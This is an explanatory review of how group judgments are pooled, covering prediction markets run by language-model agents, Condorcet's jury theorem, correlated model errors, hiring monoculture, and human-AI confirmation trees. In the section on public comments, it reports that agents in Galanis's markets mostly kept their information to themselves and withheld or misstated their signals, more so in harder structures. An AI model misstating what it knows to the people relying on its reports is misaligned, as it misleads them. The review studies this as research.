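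Galanis reports a larger and less encouraging comparison, in which Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth (2021) analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies. They found that prices contained almost all the public information but less than half of the private information held by individual traders. Other laboratory work in Maresca's review found that traders are more likely to pool their information when they have experience with the market and all know how the asset pays out.

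### Language models with private signals

Galanis tested whether LLM agents can infer one another's signals from prices. Three agents took turns trading in a market that used Hanson's rule with b = 100. There were three signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No. The agents knew who had which signals and when the contract would pay, but not whether the others' signals were Yes or No. Each agent started with £1,000. The prompt showed how various trades would change the price, so the agents did not have to calculate this themselves.

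In the first three structures, each agent knew one signal. In the Very Hard structure, each knew the other two agents' signals but not their own. All four securities were separable, so in theory the price should reach the correct value in every structure. The table shows where the price should be after each agent's first turn if all of them trade to their beliefs, followed by the median final market probability of the correct outcome.

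| Structure | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Prices in theory | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | nearly 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | nearly 1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

The Medium structure needs the least inference, because the third agent has a No signal and knows at once that the contract is worthless. In the Hard structure, the third agent has to infer both of the other signals from the price.

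The Very Hard structure is a version of an old logic puzzle about people who can see whether others have dirty faces but cannot see their own. The first agent sees two Yes signals, so it knows the total is two or three and sets the price at 0.50. The others can infer from this price that the first agent did not see two No signals, since it would then have set the price at 0. The second agent also sees two Yes signals and leaves the price at 0.50. If the third agent's signal had been No, the second agent could have deduced the full answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the second agent did not move the price, the third agent can conclude that its own signal is Yes. That makes three Yes signals, so the contract pays nothing.

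The first wave, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with eight models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Eight of the twelve teams were three copies of one model, and the other four mixed different models. Average results were much worse than the medians because some markets, including more than 19% of the Very Hard ones, ended up giving the correct outcome a probability of practically zero. The agents lost an average of £46 each, whereas they would have earned an average of £25 each at the operator's expense if they had all traded as theory predicts.

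The figure of 0.73 for the Hard structure probably overstates how well the agents reasoned. Weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 in both the Hard and Very Hard structures, although the correct price was 1 in the Hard structure and 0 in the Very Hard one. Stronger teams' prices stayed near 0.50 in both. Each structure also used only one combination of signals, so agents that simply bought when most signals were Yes would appear to pool information successfully in the Hard structure and fail to do so in the Very Hard one.

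### What made no difference

Letting agents post public comments did not make prices more accurate. In theory, comments make no difference in markets that reach the right price anyway, but many of these markets did not reach it, and a few honest sentences would have been enough to correct them. The agents mostly kept their information to themselves. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40, and they withheld or misstated their signals more often in the harder structures.

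Extending a market from three rounds to six or nine did not help either, nor did prompting agents to maximise profit over all rounds instead of only the current one. Strategic behaviour may not matter, as the theorem implies, or the agents may be unable to plan ahead. Their comments suggest the second explanation. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which markets could end, even when they knew that trading would continue. Those who traded first or second did not become more open on their own last turn, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

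The evidence for these null results varies in strength. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects of comments on the average error. But in the Hard structure, it could not reliably have detected the effect of a strategic prompt, even one that removed the typical market's error entirely. The starting price had no clear effect on average, but it affected the worst of the Very Hard markets.

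In another 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the agents general findings from the first wave as feedback. Accuracy did not improve, and agents became more secretive. This is a limited test of learning from experience, because much of the feedback listed factors that had made no difference, and none of it explained how to infer a signal from a price.

Teams that scored higher on a general index of model ability had smaller errors on average, but only because fewer of their markets had very large errors; their typical market was no more accurate.

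### Newer models and human limits

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier structures. All of their Medium markets ended within 0.1 of the correct price, compared with 69.3% in January. In the Hard structure, 51.4% came that close, compared with 43.8% for the four strongest January teams.

They did not do better in the Very Hard structure, where the errors merely changed in kind:

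| Final price, Very Hard structure | All January teams | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the correct value | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Within 0.1 of the wrong value | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Most of the change from confident errors to hedging had already appeared among the strongest January teams, so it seems to depend more on ability than on anything new in the April models. Each agent's own signals imply a probability of exactly one half, so a market that ends near 0.50 has pooled none of their information. Hedging is therefore only a modest achievement, but it is less harmful than a confident error, because anyone relying on the price can at least see that it favours neither outcome.

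People also struggle with this kind of reasoning. In Roberto Weber's 2001 experiment with the dirty-faces puzzle, nearly everyone acted as theory predicts in the simplest version, but far fewer did so when the solution took more steps. Terri Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of people in another set of games chose rationally. Only 44% also believed that others were rational and that those others believed the same of everyone else, and 22% went one step further. Galanis concludes that LLM agents have a limit of about two steps, close to the human limit. This compares different tasks, because no people traded in these markets. The models could describe the dirty-faces puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none appears to have recognised it in the market.

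### Random trades that look informed

Traders who infer information from prices can be misled by trades that contain none. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a currency that they could, at the time, convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or do nothing.

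The 10-point gap between the raised and the lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The gap should have closed quickly if prices depended only on what traders knew about the events. A later experiment in 110 markets where traders used money convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results over its first week.

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, other traders do not undo the whole change for two reasons. Traders who dislike risk limit how much they bet against a price they consider wrong. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence and revise their own estimates. In simulations where traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief, the price never moved back. Because observers cannot tell which trades reflect real knowledge, the same inference that lets an honest signal spread in Ostrovsky's theorem can also preserve the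 effect of a meaningless trade.

The differences between markets fit this explanation. After a week, prices had moved back by 47% of the original change where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, but by only 23% elsewhere. An outside forecast gives traders less reason to trust the market price. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders, moving back by 33% of the original change, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. These comparisons are between existing markets, so other differences may contribute, and the Metaculus result is only marginally significant.

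Most of the markets were small, with 27 traders on average when the experiment began. The researchers also left out any market in which a 5-point change would have cost more than about $2, so the results do not show that manipulators could cheaply shift a large election market for two months. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the change had reversed after a week.

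### AI traders in real prediction markets

In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting capital.

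The same models lost only 1.1% on average on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they began trading on 9 February. The exchanges may not explain the difference, because the models had to choose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets on Kalshi but could look for opportunities anywhere on Polymarket, where they also traded for only about half as long. One newer model gained 6% on Polymarket, but in three days of simulated trading, which is too short to mean much.

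Kalshi prices forecast US inflation and growth figures at least as well as professional forecasters did, according to a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright that Galanis cites. The models' losses suggest that they found little on the web that was not already reflected in the price, which would also explain why the models that did more research did not earn more. A model can also forecast as well as the market and still lose money to trading costs. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed old Kalshi data with simple trading agents, including one that ran on a small language model, and found that agents that trade often without regard to fees can do badly because of those fees.

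Profits and losses do not show whether AI traders make prices more accurate. The accounts in Prediction Arena were too small to move prices much, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare markets with and without AI traders. That comparison is becoming more important for ordinary investors because the US broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts and let them trade.

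## Pooling independent judgments, and why shared errors limit it

An ensemble combines separate judgments by a vote or an average. It is simpler than a market because nobody has to infer what the others know from a price. Patients get second opinions to draw on more than one judgment, and developers often send one question to several language models and take the most common answer. The benefit depends on how accurate the members are and how often they make the same mistake.

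### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting between two options, one of which is correct. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

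Suppose 15 voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least eight of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), summed over k = 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 15. The sum is about 79%. On average six of the 15 are wrong, and the majority fails only if that number rises to eight or more. Three such voters reach 65%, and 101 reach 98%.

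If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 15 is right 21% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. If one of the 15 is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right about 83% of the time, so the group would do better to let the best member decide. Giving that member five votes would do slightly better, at 91%. Either way, the group would have to know who the best member is.

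### Why separate votes are not independent

Voters who copy one another do not err independently, but voters who never see each other's votes can also make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can have common causes even when they do not influence one another. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses, think in the same concepts and sit in the same hot courtroom. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence is misleading, and so more likely that the others are wrong too.

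For example, suppose each juror has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is sound, which is 80% of the time, and a 20% chance when it is misleading. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 15 is right about 76% of the time, instead of the 79% expected if their judgments were independent. The gap widens as jurors are added. Even a jury of thousands would be right only 80% of the time, because its majority would almost certainly be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading.

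Condorcet's two premises therefore rarely hold together. Jurors' errors may well be independent among cases with exactly the same evidence and circumstances, but in some of those cases the jurors are worse than chance. Jurors may be better than chance across all cases, but then their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups may plausibly be more reliable, but that the idea of an infallible huge group is untenable.

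### What correlation does to an average

For numerical estimates, the cost of shared errors has a simple formula. Let N members estimate the same quantity, with errors that average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error). Let r be the error correlation between any two members, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together in the same proportion. The group's error is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance therefore has N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of members, all divided by N²:

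variance = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

New members shrink only the part (1 − r)/N. The part r remains however many there are. Since n independent estimates would have a variance of s²/n, the group is worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent members. The table shows this effective number for three group sizes.

| Error correlation r | 3 members | 15 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
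| 0 | 3 | 15 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With r = 0.5, averaging 15 models reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. If each model is typically off by 10 points, the average of all 15 is off by about 7.3, compared with 2.6 if their errors were independent. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share, such as overestimating by 5 points, which averaging does not remove.

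*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on a scale from 0 to 100. After controlling for the mark a human had given, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.78. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent markers. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments held back for testing, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent.

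The main shared error was that every model's marks were too close to the low 60s. Their combined marks were about 12 points too high for work that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 points too low for work marked 70 or above. Averaging could not remove this error, and at each university the average was about as accurate as the best single model. Rerunning the same model would not have helped either, because repeated runs gave almost identical marks. However, correcting Claude's bias by adding 3.9 points to each of its marks, an adjustment estimated on separate assignments, reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.

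The correlations probably overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because errors are measured against human marks, which can themselves be wrong. In older British studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers was sometimes as low as 0.47. If a lecturer marks a good essay too low and all three models mark it correctly, that counts as a shared error by the models. GPT had the lowest average error at Cambridge, Claude at Manchester Metropolitan and Gemini at Nottingham, so a university that didn't know which model suited it could use the models' average mark and lose little accuracy.

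### Page's diversity identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised an equation that people often cite in favour of diverse groups. If a group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the group's estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of the members' squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the mean of their squared distances from the group's estimate.

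Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 102 and 120. Their average is 104, so the crowd's squared error is 4² = 16. The individual squared errors are 100, 4 and 400, with a mean of 168. The guesses lie 14, 2 and 16 from the average, so diversity, the mean squared distance from the average, is (196 + 4 + 256)/3 = 152. Subtracting diversity from the mean individual error gives the crowd error, 168 − 152 = 16.

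Since diversity cannot be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But the group can do worse than its best member, as it does here: the person who guessed 102 has a squared error of only 4. More diversity does not necessarily help. If that person guesses 180 instead, diversity rises from 152 to 1,400, but the average individual error rises to 2,300 and the crowd error to 900. A new member improves the group only if they add more to diversity than to the average error, and nobody can check that without knowing the truth. The equation concerns averages and squared errors, so it does not apply to majority votes.

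The identity agrees with the correlation formula. For members with error variance s² and correlation r, diversity averages s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/N), and subtracting this from s² gives the variance derived above. When errors are highly correlated, there is little diversity to subtract.

### How often language models share wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models from different companies make different mistakes. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Helm with 71 models and HuggingFace with 349. For each pair of models, it considered only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will often agree because both are right.

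When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of such cases, so a customer who used one to check the other would almost never have caught an error that both made. Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two models are related.

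More accurate models shared more errors. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The estimate rose to about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. A shared developer added only about 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared developer or basic design added 7 or 8.

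Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than random guessers. The questions that strong models still get wrong may be those with one especially plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because strong models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The results therefore do not prove that newer models reason increasingly alike. But when many models choose the same wrong option, it harms a vote just as much whether the cause is the question or similar reasoning.

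Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grading model sometimes rejected their correct answers.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

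In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote. They gave 15 models without internet access 305 legal questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

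The 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study averaged about 75%. Their majority vote scored about ten points higher, and only four models beat it. Voting therefore helped, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not because the models fail together. They are right that shared errors limited the gain, since a majority of voters with that average ability would have been right about 98% of the time if they had erred independently. The vote also lost to Gemini because the models were unequal, with the weakest right on only 57.7% of the questions.

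At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support the researchers' claim that the collective "knows" the answer to nearly every question, and it is no evidence of hidden knowledge that a better voting rule could recover. The study tested only a plain majority vote. A vote among the four strongest models, or one that gave them more weight, might have done better.

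Condorcet's premises fail on the hardest questions. On 27 of the 305 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right, whereas random guessing would average 3.75. Some of these questions depended on a document missing from the prompt, and one required knowledge of a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. The models also tended to choose a plausible specific option when the right answer was something like "none of the above". Adding more models with the same gaps would only increase the majority for the wrong answer.

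### Monoculture

Shared errors also matter when decision-makers each act for themselves, as banks do when they decide on loans. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when all the decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike.

A person whom the shared model misjudges cannot get a different result by applying to another organisation that uses it. If ten employers each independently overlook a good applicant half the time, the chance that all ten do so is about 0.1%. If all ten use one model and it overlooks the applicant, all ten overlook the applicant, although each employer may believe it has made its own decision.

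Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would invite the same people. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since some applicants do not fit the job.

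A version in which each firm hired one person had more mixed results. The number of jobs was fixed, so a shared model affected who was hired but not the number of people hired. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better on average, because the few it favoured had many offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applicants who could send many applications. With random rankings, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely if the firms shared a model.

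### When a better model makes hiring worse

An accurate shared model can harm some applicants, and Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that it can also make hiring worse for the firms. In their setup, two firms hire in random order from the same pool, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

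A simplified example shows how this can happen. One candidate is outstanding, and the rest are of no particular value. The two firms' own evaluators each rank the outstanding candidate first with probability 50%, independently of each other, while the algorithm does so with probability 70%. Any ranking that doesn't put this candidate first puts them last.

- If both firms use their own evaluators, one of them hires the outstanding candidate unless both evaluators fail, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, or 37.5% per firm.
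- If both use the algorithm, the probability is only 70%, or 35% per firm, because when the algorithm fails, both firms miss the candidate.
- If only one uses the algorithm, the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%, of which 52.5% goes to the firm with the algorithm and 32.5% to the other.

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Adopting it raises a firm's chance from 37.5% to 52.5% if the other firm hasn't adopted it, and from 32.5% to 35% if the other has. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have had without the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's road network, where adding a link makes every journey longer.

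Their theorem covers many kinds of ranking errors but needs two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. This is not true of every more accurate algorithm. In the example, one that was right more than 75% of the time would leave both firms better off than their own evaluators did.

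Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the example, the equilibrium achieves 70% out of a possible 85%, which is about 82% of the best possible value.

To see why, consider the people hired in the best possible arrangement. In equilibrium, some of them have already been hired by firms that chose earlier, so their value is not lost. The others are still available when the firm that hires them in the best arrangement makes its choice. That firm could switch to the advice it uses in the best arrangement, and would then do at least as well on average as it does in that arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, the firms' actual hires must be worth at least as much as this second group. One of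 the two groups contains at least half of the total value, so the equilibrium hires are worth at least half as much as the best possible ones.

The proof requires that each source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this condition without limit, for instance because they all undervalue the same kind of candidate, there is no limit on the loss. Kleinberg and colleagues call the result close to optimal, but that description is generous because the guarantee allows half the value to be lost. The guarantee also covers only the total value of those hired, so it does not protect a good applicant from rejection by every firm.

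### One good model or several poor ones

Variety can reduce accuracy if it means using worse models. A single voter who is right 80% of the time beats the majority of Condorcet's 15 independent voters, who are each right 60% of the time. When errors are correlated, a much smaller advantage is enough. By the formula for averages, one model beats the average of 15 others whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 if its typical error is 27% smaller than theirs. At the correlation that Corsi and colleagues measured, one model's typical error needs to be only about 8% smaller to beat an average of three.

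In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms got the best candidates when they used the newest model from each of five companies, although those models shared more errors than a random selection did. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on the same one. That model was picked at random and could be weak, so the simulation doesn't show whether the firms would have lost anything by all using the best one.

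The Colombian test gives a stronger reason to rely on one model, because Gemini was significantly more accurate than each of the others. But the researchers knew it was the best only after grading the answers. A law firm without such a test might pick one of the 11 models that did worse than the vote.

### Training models to fail on different cases

Another possibility is to train models that are all accurate but fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how far this is possible when all the training data come from one dataset. They aim to make it unlikely that all k models misjudge the same person.

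One method is to give each model its own part of the data. Let q be the probability that a model trained on a fresh sample misjudges a particular person. If k models learn from separate samples of that size, the probability that they all misjudge the person is q^k, which is 0.8% for three models with q = 0.2. But three models need three times as much data as one. If the total amount of data is fixed, each model gets less and may be less accurate. Even so, Cohen and colleagues show that when some available rule fits the truth perfectly, two models trained on separate halves of the data can have a better worst-case rate of joint failure than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

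The other method trains every model on the same data but repeats the random choices that training involves, such as a model's starting values. This helps only if errors come mainly from those choices. Let ρ (rho) be an upper limit on the probability that a prediction changes when the data are replaced by a new sample but the random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the probability that all k models misjudge the person is at most

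(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 2.7%. A method that gives stable predictions across datasets can produce varied models because, if the data hardly affect a prediction, mistakes must come from the random choices in training, and new choices give each model another chance to be right. Such stable training needs a lot of data, and splitting the dataset usually needs less.

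Neither method can replace missing information. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with an unusual career path. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case all the models trained on it may reject such people. With 5,000 applicants, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases only more data can make joint failure rare.

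Their measure suits an applicant who needs just one bank to say yes. The disadvantage for the banks is that models with different errors also give unqualified borrowers more chances to find a lender that misjudges them. The results are theoretical and concern yes-or-no predictions. The researchers leave to future work the case of models that share pretrained components, which is common in systems built on language models. A clinic that buys three commercial models cannot split their training data, but it can test them on its own past cases and keep the ones that fail on different patients, or add a doctor, whose mistakes may overlap less with the models'.

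## Groups that mix humans and AI

A doctor who joins a panel of AI models improves it only if the panel uses the doctor's judgment in cases where the models are wrong. A mixed group achieves what researchers call complementarity when it is more accurate than both its best human-only version and its best AI-only version. Suppose a hospital's doctors are right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone is right 85% of the time. The AI has helped the doctors, but the hospital has not achieved complementarity.

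Most mixed groups fall short of this standard. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, which leaves out the resources needed to achieve it. The accuracy of the best human-only group also depends on how many people it may include. If doctors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of fifteen is right 95% of the time. A fair comparison of human-only and mixed groups therefore has to count how many human judgments each group uses as well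 as how often it is right.

### Advice and independent judgments

There are two main ways to combine a person's judgement with an AI's. When the AI acts as an adviser, the person sees its answer and then decides. In independent aggregation, the person and the AI each judge without seeing the other's answer, and their answers are then combined.

People who see an AI's advice before making their own judgment can lose the independence that makes a second judgment useful. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and two doctors see its verdict before giving their own. If both adopt it, a vote among the three is right exactly when the AI is, so the doctors add no accuracy. Real doctors do not always defer, but whenever they defer to a wrong verdict, the group loses a chance to catch the error.

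*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The study used the most common answer among three human raters. On questions that the model Claude Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right only 20.6% of the time. On questions that Sonnet got right, seeing its answers raised the raters' accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a test of overall accuracy alone would not have shown the loss of useful corrections.

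A second kind of help, in which Gemini split each question into smaller parts and filled in many of the answers, had a similar effect. Raters' accuracy in recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and 84.9% with the second. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the help caused these changes.

People can also misuse advice by treating it as new evidence when it repeats what they already know. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings of the scans.

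*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when such double counting does harm. Let λ be the overlap, roughly the share of the AI's information that the human already has. For a weak AI, the human's expected error changes in proportion to 2λ − 1. The AI's information lowers the error by one unit, but counting the shared part twice raises it by 2λ units, so a weak AI makes the decision worse if the overlap is above one half.

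### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simple rule for combining independent judgements. One human and one AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two humans and an AI, but the second human judges only the cases on which the first human and the AI disagree.

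Let h be the probability that a human is right and a the probability that the AI is right, and suppose that all errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three cases:

- The first human and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

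With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, these come to 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, so the tree is right 82.6% of the time. The first human and the AI agree with probability 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The other 38% of cases need a second human, so each case takes 1.38 human judgments on average.

A majority vote among three humans is right 78.4% of the time. The vote takes an average of 2.42 judgments per case if the third person judges only when the first two disagree. The tree is more accurate than this vote here and needs 43% fewer human judgments. It is also more accurate than the AI alone, so it achieves complementarity against a vote of three. The table shows the results with better and worse AIs when each human is right 70% of the time.

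| AI alone | Confirmation tree | Human judgments per case |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |

With the 90% accurate AI, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone. The tree overrules the AI only when both humans disagree with it, and this improves accuracy only if two humans who agree are more reliable than the AI. Two people who are each right 70% of the time are right in about 84% of the cases where they agree (0.49 out of 0.49 + 0.09), so an AI that is right more often than that is more accurate alone.

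Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes of 15 people in all six datasets. This would be impossible with the independent 70% voters above, and it shows how much people's errors overlap in practice.

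The tree was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset, so it never achieved complementarity. Berger and colleagues defend it mainly on the grounds that at least one human has approved every final decision. Human approval matters where the law or the public requires someone to be accountable, but requiring it reduced accuracy on these six tasks.

An organisation can also adjust which errors the tree makes. Many AIs give a probability, and the organisation can choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive finding. A cancer clinic that wants to avoid missing tumours can set the threshold low, so that the AI flags more images. At the lowest setting the AI flags every image, so a positive result needs only one of the two humans to flag it too, while at the highest setting the AI flags none, so both humans must agree.

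### The tree against advice

In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers compared the tree with AI advice on ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. Unlike in the six-dataset test, some human-AI combinations beat the AI alone. Where humans with AI advice did so, the tree was even more accurate.

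The difference comes from how each method handles disagreement. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while the second human in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second human rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

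The tree still does better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. The AI disagreed with a person's first judgment and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The tree gained about 7.8 points on the first group (21% × 37 points) and lost about 4.3 on the second (13% × 33 points), for a net gain of 3.5 points, which is close to the pooled estimate.

Advice could beat the tree if people used it better. Under the independence formula, the tree is as accurate as an advised person who accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, each with probability h. Someone who can tell good advice from bad more reliably than that does not need a tiebreaker, and neither does someone who does little better than chance but has a much better AI to follow. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives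 the tree an accuracy of only about 69%, so a person would do better by always following the AI.

Explanations did not reliably make advice more useful. In 16 comparisons with advisers that explained their answers, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three, all of which involved the hotel reviews.

The tree also took more human work than advice, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. An organisation might narrow the gap in accuracy by using that extra work for a second advised opinion instead. It could also get more from the tree by reserving its best people for tiebreaks. People in the lowest third for accuracy did 17 points better in the tree than with advice when the tiebreaker came from the top third, but about one point worse with a tiebreaker from the bottom third.

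Both studies recombined judgments that people had already made, so nobody worked in a confirmation tree. A second doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed might judge the case more carefully, or might start guessing which of the two gave which answer.

### Whether people and models make different mistakes

Independent aggregation works best when people and AI fail on different cases. Shi and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The error correlation between human raters and a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. If the formula for averages applied, a human and a model together would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and the two models to about 1.25.

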